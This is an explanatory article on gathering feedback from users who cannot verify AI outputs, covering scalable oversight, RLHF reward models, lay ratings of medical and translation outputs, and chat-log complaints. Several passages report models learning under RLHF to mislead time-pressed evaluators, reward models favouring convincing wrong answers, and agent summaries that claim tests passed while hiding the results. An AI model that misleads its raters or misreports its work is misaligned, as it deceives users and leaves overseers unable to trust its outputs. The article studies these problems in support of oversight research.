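# Collecting human feedback from users who cannot verify AI outputs

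## Why some users cannot check what an AI system gives them

Developers improve chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems partly with user feedback, which is any signal from a user that is used to change the system, such as a rating, a click, a message, an edit or an example of how to do the task. Much of that feedback comes from people who cannot tell whether the output is correct. The verification gap is the difference between what is correct and what such a user can establish as correct. A system that learns from users' approval also learns from their mistakes, so the gap affects training as well as the user. Research on this problem is usually called scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided.

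### What a thumbs-up is worth

Suppose an elderly woman with weak kidneys asks a chatbot how much of a newly prescribed medicine she may take in a day. The chatbot replies clearly, giving a dose in milligrams, and she presses the thumbs-up button. The developer now has a record of her question, the reply and her rating. From the rating, the developer can reasonably infer that the reply was relevant, that she understood it and that nothing in it annoyed her. The developer can't infer that the dose was right, because she had no way of knowing that when she pressed the button. The record also doesn't include whether she took the dose or how she felt a week later.

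The number could easily be wrong. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* tested several chatbots on data from real geriatric patients and found that answer quality ranged from −19.0% to 95.2% depending on the chatbot, on a scale that can go below zero. Quality fell as kidney function declined and patients took more medicines, so errors were most likely for the patients who most needed an accurate dose.

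A layperson's approval can be weak evidence that an AI system's answer is accurate. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians grade 150 answers that the language model GPT-3 wrote to patients' questions, then asked 96 members of the public whether answers drawn from that set were valid. The participants judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones valid. In the full set, 56% of the answers were of high accuracy. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" raises the probability that an answer is accurate from 56% to roughly 58%, while a "no" lowers it to about 33%. Most of the information therefore comes from the rare rejections, which is consistent with a remark in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

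These figures warrant some caution because the raters were only imagining themselves as patients, GPT-3 is an old model, and "low accuracy" included answers that most of the physicians had only marked "maybe". The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that a person judges to be correct) may well be lower than 87% for answers that are flatly wrong.

### Knowledge, access and observation

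Some users cannot check an AI system's output because they lack the relevant knowledge. Examples include a patient asking for medical advice, a business owner reading a contract that a chatbot drafted, and someone who describes an app in plain language (a practice known as vibe coding) and cannot read the resulting code. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) uses health advice as its leading example. GPT-3 had been trained on a large amount of text about symptoms and remedies, probably enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but people who understand less than the model will struggle to tell whether it is giving the best advice it can.

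Other users know the subject but cannot see or read the source material. A blind person who asks for a description of a photograph cannot compare it with the picture. A blind art historian may know more about painting than almost any sighted person and still be unable to tell whether the model invented a figure in the background. Similarly, an English speaker who doesn't read French cannot check the translation of a French letter, even with the original in front of him.

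Some users could judge the evidence but never see it, a problem called missing observation. An AI agent that books travel or edits software works through tool calls, the steps in which it runs a search, opens a file or executes a program. A product may hide these and show only a closing summary, so a user who reads that all the tests passed hasn't seen the test results. Length has the same effect when users don't have time to read everything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. Most of these evaluators described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and they could presumably have found the answer with more time. They misjudged about four outputs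 in ten, compared with the five expected from random guessing, and the model had not yet been trained on human approval.

The causes overlap. Someone who reads no French lacks both knowledge and access, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes vibe coders as weak supervisors partly because they lack expertise and partly because checking takes more time and effort than they have. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because they need different remedies. Explaining the technical terms may help the patient, but it doesn't help the user whose assistant never displayed its tool calls. A second person can check the translation if they read French. Asking ten more patients to vote on the dose would help less, because they are likely to lack the same knowledge as the first and make the same mistake. A mistake that most users make on the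 same output is called a shared error, and adding votes does not remove it.

### What these users do know

People who cannot check an answer still know what they were trying to do and which of two versions they prefer. They know facts about their own situation that no model can look up, such as what other medicines they are taking. They often find out whether the answer worked.

A randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, shows how often users leave out facts that a model needs, and how much those facts matter. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios, some with a language model and some with whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the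 same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. Part of the gap came from information that users did not give the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only some of the relevant facts, and in 7 of those 16 the user supplied more later. Users were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. Of the conditions in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, compared with 34.0% of all the conditions that the models mentioned, so users did barely better than a random draw from the suggestions. The trial ran in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and Bean and colleagues leave open whether the gap would be smaller with stronger models.

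So these users were poor at telling the model's true statements from its false ones, but only they could supply the facts it needed. Some did better than the averages suggest. A few steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and one seems to have withheld a piece of information to test the model's suggestions against it, which takes no medical training.

Outcomes are good evidence of whether an AI output was right when they arrive quickly and have one likely cause. If a web page fails to load, the user knows something is wrong with it. But a patient can feel fine after a week on the wrong dose, so feeling fine is weak evidence that the dose is right.

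This suggests splitting the user's verdict into two questions, whether the answer is what she wanted and whether it is true. She is the best authority on the first but may be unable to judge the second. OpenAI lists correct answers and answers that users like as separate things it tries to reward in training, but a single thumbs-up button combines the two.

Many requests involve both what the user wants and whether the output provides it. The business owner wants protection if a supplier delivers late, but whether clause nine provides it is a legal question. A reader commenting on Cotra's post used the same example of an owner and a lawyer, and noted that people have struggled with this problem for centuries without a good solution. The owner's authority over their own wishes is also limited, because they have a rough idea of what they want but don't know enough law to make it precise. Zhou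 and colleagues call the resulting shortfall in instructions the specification gap.

### How ratings enter training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use such judgements to train a model. In outline, it has four steps.

1. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses.
2. People look at the model's outputs and score them or, very often, pick the better of two.
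3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those human judgements.
4. The main model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

For pairwise choices, step 3 usually fits a score r to each output so that the probability of a person preferring output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The formula does not include correctness, so if people reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the best-fitting scores rank it highest.

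González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list labels, corrections and comments in ordinary language as forms of feedback alongside pairwise choice. A user gives a correction by changing something the system has produced or is doing, and a demonstration by producing an example of the wanted behaviour herself. Developers can also infer implicit feedback from what users do or say next, without asking for a rating. Users need different skills to give each form of feedback. Someone who cannot write code can hardly demonstrate it, but she can say that a button is in the wrong place.

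Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that people tend to conflate when they say "reward". Correctness, written R*, is what the developer wants. In practice it means a gold label, which is the best judgement available from an answer key, exhaustive tests or unhurried experts. The human rating, R^human, is the rating an individual person gives, usually in limited time. The reward model's prediction of that rating, R^train, is what training increases, because asking a person to rate every response would cost too much.

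The example of the woman with weak kidneys shows how they differ. Suppose the chatbot could give her either of two replies. Reply A confidently states a dose that is too high for her, with a tidy explanation. Reply B correctly explains that the dose depends on a blood test and asks for the result. The values below are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| Reward | Where it comes from | Reply A (wrong, convincing) | Reply B (correct, less satisfying) |
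|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, R* | Unhurried experts | 0 | 1 |
| Human rating, R^human | The patient | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted rating, R^train | Reward model | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Training on the bottom row makes replies like A more common. The reward model in this example scores the wrong reply higher because it has predicted the patient's taste nearly perfectly.

Reward models also fail by mispredicting how people will rate an output. In a 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts that Cotra describes, optimising too hard against the reward model produced repetitive, offensive summaries that were obviously bad but had high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues regard such failures as less harmful, because people who recognise a bad output can reject it. More ratings help a reward model predict people better, but they don't narrow the gap between the patient's rating and the truth, which Wen and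 colleagues set out to measure in their experiments on misleading outputs.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Developers often judge the quality of ratings by how much raters agree. Agreement measures reliability, which is whether ratings match each other, between people or for one person over time. Validity is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure. Ratings can be reliable without being valid, like the readings of a bathroom scale that always shows four kilos too much.

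Wen and colleagues measured how well evaluators' judgements matched each other and how well they matched the correct answer on the same task. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes each to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The correct answer came from a much larger set of tests, 34 per problem on average. The students' judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with correctness. A likely reason is that their tests were few and simple. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided large numbers and complicated text, so their tests would miss a program that failed only on hard inputs. An automatic evaluator that ran only the two easiest tests correlated at 0.59 with the students' judgements, close to the 0.63 between students.

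Adding raters would help only up to a limit. If raters are interchangeable, the average of k of them correlates with correctness at 0.49 / √((1 + 0.63(k − 1)) / k). Three raters give 0.56. With unlimited raters the correlation levels off at about 0.62, because averaging does not remove the errors raters share. The sample is small and correlations between judgements of this kind are crude, so the second decimal means little, but other numbers would also give a limit.

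### Sandwiching

Users cannot report mistakes they do not notice, so a method meant to help them needs an outside test. Cotra proposed one she called sandwiching. The model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another, and researchers look for a method that lets the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. Her examples were people who cannot code training a model to write short functions, people who know very little economics or physics training one to answer long questions in those fields, and people fluent in only one of two languages training a translator. In a reply under her post, she endorsed a strict version of the test, in which the experts' data should play no part in the training being tested.

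The result is easiest to read as the share of the gap between unaided non-experts and experts that the aid closes. If non-experts get 60% of judgements right alone and 75% with the aid, and experts get 90%, the aid has closed half the gap. The unaided score matters as much as the experts' score, since 75% could otherwise reflect an easy task.

The results of a sandwiching test depend heavily on who plays the non-expert. One commenter on Cotra's post suggested using people who could do the task but giving them too little time or withholding some of the facts. That is easy to arrange, but these people lack time or information rather than expertise, and an aid that works for a hurried expert may fail a patient. Zhou and colleagues ran most of their sandwiching test for website planning with a language model as the non-expert, after checking the simulation against real users. Bean and colleagues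 give some reason to worry about such substitutes. When they put language models in the patients' place, the simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to the human scores.

The experts whose judgments serve as the reference can also be wrong. The physicians who graded the GPT-3 answers for Shekar and colleagues knew that a model had written them. Six other physicians judged the same answers mixed with doctors' answers, without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two. Physicians who knew the source rated the model's answers clearly lower. Some of the "low accuracy" answers that the public accepted may therefore have been more accurate than their label suggested.

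## What ratings and clicks reveal about quality

### The value of one approval

Suppose 70% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and users approve 90% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, users approve 630 correct ones and 195 wrong ones, so an approved answer is correct with probability 630/825, or about 76%. Approval therefore raises the probability that an answer is correct by about six points, from 70%.

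The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, t the true positive rate (the share of correct answers that users approve) and f the false positive rate. Then

P(correct | approved) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

P(correct | rejected) = p(1 − t) / (p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f. In the example, t/f is about 1.38, so an approval raises the odds from 7:3 to 9.7:3. If users approve wrong answers as often as correct ones, t/f is 1 and their approval carries no information. In the GPT-3 study by Shekar and colleagues, t/f was only about 1.09.

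The table keeps t at 90% and varies the other two quantities.

| Answers that are correct (p) | Wrong answers that users approve (f) | Chance of being correct if approved | Chance of being correct if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 76% | 40% |
| 70% | 30% | 88% | 25% |
| 95% | 65% | 96% | 84% |

A rejection is more informative than an approval in the first row. In the last row, where 95% of answers are correct, most rejected answers are also correct, and users merely disliked or misread them. Training a model this strong to avoid whatever users reject would mostly steer it away from correct answers.

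Ratings alone don't reveal t or f, so a developer needs experts to label a sample of the rated answers as correct or wrong. A sample with about 100 wrong answers is enough to estimate f to within nine percentage points either way. To find that many wrong answers, the experts have to label about 330 answers if 70% are correct, and 2,000 if 95% are correct.

Collecting more ratings per answer helps less when users make the same mistakes. If ten users approved an answer and their mistakes were independent, the odds that it is correct would rise by a factor of 1.38 to the tenth power, about 26, bringing the probability to 98%. The true probability is usually lower because users share some errors.

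### Star ratings on eBay

In an early test with real users, *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) studied shoppers' ratings of product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. When a shopper moved the mouse over a title on a product page, the page showed the English original and invited the shopper to rate the translation out of five stars. Shoppers gave 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars. The site didn't explain what the stars meant, and a shopper who knew no English could understand little of the original.

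Three bilingual experts then re-rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings had effectively no correlation with the shoppers' averages (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Most titles were strings of keywords rather than sentences, which probably made them hard to grade.

The correlation is probably missing because the shoppers were rating something other than the quality the experts judged. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest the photograph, the product itself or satisfaction with the purchase, and they cannot rule out deliberately false ratings. Noise alone is a less likely explanation. If kappa is a rough measure of how reliable one expert's rating is, and the shoppers were equally noisy judges of the same quality, the two sets of ratings should correlate at about 0.19 (√0.12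 for a single shopper times √0.29 for the average of three experts), which 1,000 titles are enough to detect.

Three other experts had the simpler task of saying whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shopper ratings. Their kappa was higher, at 0.45, and a majority of them agreed with the shopper on 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and dispute low ones. A low rating on eBay was therefore an unreliable sign of a bad translation, whereas OpenAI found that a thumbs-down on ChatGPT usually means something went wrong.

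The experts could be wrong as well. One product title listed bush beans in three colours: yellow Berggold, purple King and green Top Crop. The Spanish translation left "Bean Bush" in English and attached "King" to the wrong variety. Shoppers gave it one star, but the first group of experts gave it an average of 4.66, and the second group called the shoppers' rating incorrect. Given the translation errors, a Spanish gardener might well agree with the shoppers.

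The researchers then used this feedback to train a translation model that had learned from 2.7 million sentence pairs but had never seen a product title. They measured its output by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a human translator's. After training with the stars as the reward, the model scored 28.19, slightly below its starting score of 28.38. Shuffling the stars at random among the titles also gave 28.19, so the model had learned nothing from the ratings.

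A reward model did not help. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with real star ratings, and it greatly overestimated the quality of translations with serious faults. Training against it raised the predicted rating by 1.49 points but barely changed the BLEU score.

Training the model on only the five-star titles improved its translations, but the improvement came from showing it product titles, whatever their rating. When the researchers trained it to imitate the five-star translations, BLEU rose to 34.35, compared with 34.16 for a random sample of the same size and 34.47 for all the titles. Without the random sample, the experiment would have seemed to show that user ratings helped.

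### What the clicks added

Kreutzer and colleagues had better results with a signal from eBay's search engine. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, the system translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored the query with the title and its translation. The researchers discarded records in which translation left the query unchanged or more than 90% of the words in the translated query were missing from the English title. That left 164,065 records, 15% of the original collection.

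Their reward favours translations that contain the shopper's own words. For a word w and a query q, match(w, q) is 1 if w appears in q and 0 if it does not. They call the score for a whole title recall, and in their worked example it is

recall = (query words that appear in the translated title) / (words in the query)

although the formula that they print divides by the length of the title instead. The example is a search for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The system correctly translated "candado" as "lock", but it then translated "lock" in a product title as "cerradura", which usually means the lock on a door. The title contained "bicicleta" but not "candado", so its recall was 0.5.

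In training, each word of a translation received its own reward, with some tolerance for spelling differences. The researchers also trained the model to imitate the logged translations in the ordinary way, because a model trained on the reward alone would learn to write titles containing only query words.

| How the researchers trained the model | BLEU | Recall of query words |
|---|---|---|
| No product titles (starting model) | 28.38 | 46% |
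| Stars as the reward | 28.19 | not reported |
| Shuffled stars as the reward | 28.19 | not reported |
| Imitating five-star titles | 34.35 | not reported |
| Imitating all rated titles | 34.47 | 63% |
| Imitating all clicked titles | 34.39 | 63% |
| Clicked titles with the query reward | 34.52 | 68% |

Kreutzer and colleagues report a gain of six BLEU points over the starting model for the query reward, but most of that gain again comes from exposure to product titles. Imitating the clicked titles without the reward already gave 34.39 BLEU. The reward itself added 0.13 BLEU and five points of recall, and it reduced the translation edit rate, the amount of editing needed to match the human translation, from 47.94 to 46.91. These gains are small, though the star ratings had produced none. The rise in recall was partly to be expected, because the reward measures almost the same thing.

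The shopper's query was probably more informative than her click. She may click because of the photograph, so the click is weak evidence about the translation. Her query contains the word a Spanish speaker uses for the thing she wants, and the click links that word to a product. She can supply this information without reading English or judging a translation, much as people supply facts in follow-up messages to a chatbot. The signal covers only the words people search for, though, so a title can include every word of the query and still give the wrong size.

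### Scales, pairwise choices and consistent raters

Before the eBay study, a simulation gave reason to think that noisy ratings would be good enough. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained translation models on automatic scores distorted to resemble human ratings. Models still improved by at least a point when the scores were only 0 or 1. Adding as much random variation as real people show cut the improvement by about 30%. To imitate harsh and generous raters, the researchers replaced each score s, between 0 and 1, with s^ρ. Most values of ρ reduced the improvement by less than a tenth, but the harshest reduced it by 35% for Chinese.

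None of these distortions represents the errors of a user who cannot read the original. The random variation was independent from one rating to the next, so it averages out over many ratings, and replacing s with s^ρ never changes which of two translations scores higher. But a user who falls for a fluent mistranslation ranks the worse translation first, and will probably do so every time.

The eBay results therefore left open whether better ways of asking would help. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that the star ratings had failed because they were unreliable, and tested two ways of collecting ratings in a laboratory study at Heidelberg. They used 800 machine translations into English, two for each of 400 German sentences from a collection of translated TED talks. Sixteen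 students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Another 14 saw both translations of a sentence together and chose the better one or said they had no preference. All the students were fluent in both languages. They saw a quarter of the material twice, so the researchers could check whether each student's judgments were consistent.

The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but the two are not directly comparable.

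| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Five-point scale | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, unprocessed | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After normalising each rater | 0.28 | does not apply |
| After dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 remain) | 0.39 (5 of 14 remain) |
| After dropping disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Normalising means subtracting a rater's average from each of their ratings and dividing the result by the spread of those ratings. A 4 then counts as mild criticism from someone who averages 4.5 and as high praise from someone who averages 2.5. The figures in the five-point column for dropping raters and translations include this step. Pairwise choices have no rater average or spread to correct for.

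The students found comparing two translations slightly easier than scoring one, as people often assume. They rated comparing 5.7 out of 10 for ease and scoring 4.8. They were also more consistent with themselves when comparing, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. They agreed with each other no better when comparing than when scoring. They had trouble choosing when both translations contained errors or were much alike, and a choice doesn't record whether both were good or both were bad.

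Agreement improved most when the researchers dropped raters who contradicted themselves. They chose their cut-offs using the same data, so the new agreement figures are somewhat inflated. The method also requires showing people the same item twice, which live products seldom do. Statistical weighting can reduce the influence of raters who seem unreliable without discarding their ratings.

Because 800 translations are very few for training a translation model, the researchers trained a reward model on the five-point ratings and used it to score new translations. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1, compared with 27.8 for a reward model trained on the pairwise choices and 27.5 for training directly on the 800 ratings. A reward model trained on automatic scores for the same translations, computed from human reference translations, reached 28.2, so the students' ratings were almost as useful as the automatic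 scores. Dropping the inconsistent raters nearly doubled agreement but left BLEU at 28.1. The reward model also learned from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores, which may account for some of the gain.

Normalising would work just as well with raters who read only English, since it needs only the ratings. The consistency filter would also run, but it might select the wrong people. In one sample translation, the speaker tells a computer to "take the 10 percent of the sequences that have come to my prescription". In the German, he asks for the sequences that came closest to his specifications. A reader without German can see that the English is odd and mark it down. If the translation had instead said "furthest from my specifications", in good English, only someone who knew German would have noticed the error. The filter would keep a rater who always penalises odd English and never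 catches a fluent error, because his ratings are perfectly consistent.

Such ratings still correlate with accuracy when inaccurate translations also read badly. That was probably common in 2018 but is presumably less common with current models, which write fluently even when they are wrong.

### Lay ratings of medical answers

Later studies have asked members of the public to rate language models' answers to medical questions, where fluent errors are more serious. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar et al., 2025) also collected ratings of doctors' answers. Participants judged 87% of the model's low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers. They trusted the two about equally (4.06 out of 5 for the low-accuracy answers and 3.85 for the doctors') and were about as likely to follow the advice in either. None of these differences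 was statistically significant.

The doctors' answers came from an online forum, and some were terse or garbled. One began by repeating the patient's question in clinical shorthand. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the model's, so they may have marked the doctors down for their writing. That would still make the ratings less reliable as evidence of accuracy.

Asking users how confident they are may not help much. In a separate experiment, 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time. On the low-accuracy AI answers, their average confidence was 3.94 out of 5 when they guessed correctly and 4.02 when they guessed wrongly. Keeping only the confident guesses would not have raised the share that were correct, though guessing an answer's source is a different task from judging its accuracy.

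The extreme case is a user who approves everything. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten Italian laypeople with an average age of 60 found every ChatGPT answer trustworthy. Experts gave the answers an average accuracy score of 4.1, but only 3.7 in one scenario. Because the laypeople approved every answer, their ratings could not distinguish the weaker answers from the rest.

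*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated the answers for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on them, and gave all three models similarly favourable scores.

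The contrast is weaker than it looks. The two groups answered different questions, so the lay scores might have been level even if the laypeople had noticed everything the physicians did. The physicians also flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings, so there were few gross errors to notice. The researchers limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens, a little over 200 words, which may explain part of the difference the physicians saw.

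The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. If that pattern is real, a developer who rewarded ease of understanding would be favouring less accurate answers. Laypeople put more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians rated more accurate. Either result could be due to chance, because there were few raters and many pairs of scales to compare, but the ChatGPT result deserves a larger study.

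High ratings from lay users can be accurate. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that people often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers. The studies it covered generally found no major harmful errors, but they did find occasional inaccuracies. When most answers are good, users are right to approve most of them, and the developer learns little from each approval.

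Patients can also be critical. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* had a panel of patients rate replies to messages from people with cancer. On general patient education, the panel trusted the chatbot and the physicians about equally. On medical decisions, it rated the chatbot "slightly trustworthy" or worse 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians. The patients evidently did not approve every fluent-sounding reply, but average scores cannot show whether they gave lower ratings to the replies that were wrong.

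Less expertise does not always make people more generous raters. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, clinicians and ChatGPT-4 answered questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Specialists in the disease gave the answers 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, while clinicians from outside the field gave 3.96. But stricter raters are not necessarily better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may simply take half a point off every answer, a difference that normalising the scores would remove.

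In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, beginner, advanced and expert evaluators compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about medicines. Evaluators at all three levels preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time and agreed almost perfectly (alpha = 0.943). They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors (alpha = 0.486). The beginner reported errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. The expert also found errors in 17% of the physicians' answers, about three times as many as the beginner did.

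So a beginner could prefer the same answer as an expert while missing errors that the expert caught. Their shared preference may have come partly from style, since both rated the physicians' language more highly. If so, they would no longer agree closely when comparing two equally well-written answers, which is the comparison a developer of a fluent chatbot usually needs.

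## What follow-up messages in a conversation reveal

A user who never presses a rating button may still object, ask again or say thank you in the next message. These messages are implicit feedback, and they can be more informative than a star rating or a click because the user often says what was wrong. But developers need to find them among ordinary messages and work out whether the user was right.

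### Finding feedback in a chat log

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to find the feedback. They gave it a whole conversation and told it to copy out any passage about the assistant's performance, give each passage one of five labels, and ignore ordinary messages such as new questions.

| Class | Example | What the user needs to know |
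|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "By house, I mean apartments" | What she meant |
| Objection with a correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | What she asked for or, if she corrects a fact, the right answer |
| Objection without a correction | "That is incorrect" | That something is wrong, though she may only suspect it |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | Nothing |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | Nothing |

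The second class combines corrections about the request with factual corrections, but only factual corrections require the user to know the right answer. A user who writes "I said Tuesday" knows what she said. If she isn't an expert and writes "no, the maximum is 500 milligrams", she may be wrong, but her message gets the same label.

Automatic detection of feedback can be inaccurate. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Newer models probably do better. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, hand-checked 200 labels from the more recent gpt-oss-120b and found that most of its positive and negative labels were right.

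Estimates of how common feedback is depend on the definition. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of the later user messages in a conversation, and most of it was negative. Peng and colleagues used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages and told it to choose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong. It labeled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues count a message such as "Could you label the y-axis?" as feedback because the first answer fell short, but under a stricter rule it could count as a new request.

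### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps train a model. They used two collections of real conversations: LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. They took 20,000 conversations from each, all of which GPT-4o-mini had marked as containing a complaint.

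GPT-4o-mini then wrote two replacements for each criticised response, one based only on the user's request and one based on the request, the original response and the complaint. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set or the other. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer requests from real users.

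| Training conversations and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Including the complaint improved three of the four MT-Bench scores and lowered all four WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows their instructions less closely.

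An example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. Her complaint is used to write a new, vegan recipe, but in training that recipe is paired with her original request, which never mentioned veganism. The model may learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9% as feedback that would improve the answer for other people asking the same question. Liu and colleagues trained on both this general feedback and feedback specific to one user, so their worse results on WildBench don't show that the general feedback is useless.

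Another experiment used only whether the feedback was positive or negative, ignoring its content. Vicuna was trained with KTO, a method that makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. Its MT-Bench score barely changed, but its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the LMSYS data and to 24.3 after training on WildChat.

Praise was a poor guide partly because of who gave it. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were on average lower in quality than a random sample of requests. Many were jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules), and the users praised the model for complying.

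### Whether automatic judges notice corrections

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than such results suggest, because the usual evaluation does not detect the improvement. That evaluation uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person.

In an experiment, two models, Gemini-3-Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revised the same 1,000 criticised responses from real conversations, once with the user's feedback and once without it. A third model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, checked whether each revision had resolved the complaint. In a separate comparison, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

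| Result on real conversations | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint resolved, with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Complaint resolved, without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Judge preferred the revision with feedback | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision without feedback | 55.4% | 51.8% |

In 215 cases, Gemini-3-Flash resolved the complaint only when it had the feedback, and the judge preferred the resolved version in 34% of them. Qwen3-8B had 274 such cases, and the judge preferred the resolved version in 54%.

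The researchers also ran a test with known errors. Gemini-3-Flash inserted errors into answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code. In one example, it removed a condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that the command would delete every account. It then wrote the feedback that a user might give. In 205 cases, the larger model fixed the error with this feedback but not without it, and the judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of those cases.

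When nothing else differed, the judge could recognise these errors, preferring the original answer to the corrupted one at least 96% of the time for every type of error. It had difficulty comparing two rewritten answers. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have rewarded.

Judges also had trouble with errors that models could not fix alone. When Gemini-3-Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected one in 87.7% of cases where Qwen could have fixed the error without help, but in 72.2% of cases where Qwen had needed feedback. A developer who relies on such a judge may therefore undervalue feedback where the model most needs it.

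### Whether the user was right

The test with planted errors shows what a model can do with an accurate complaint, but not that users would make one, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback. Someone who cannot read database commands would probably not notice the missing condition until the accounts were gone.

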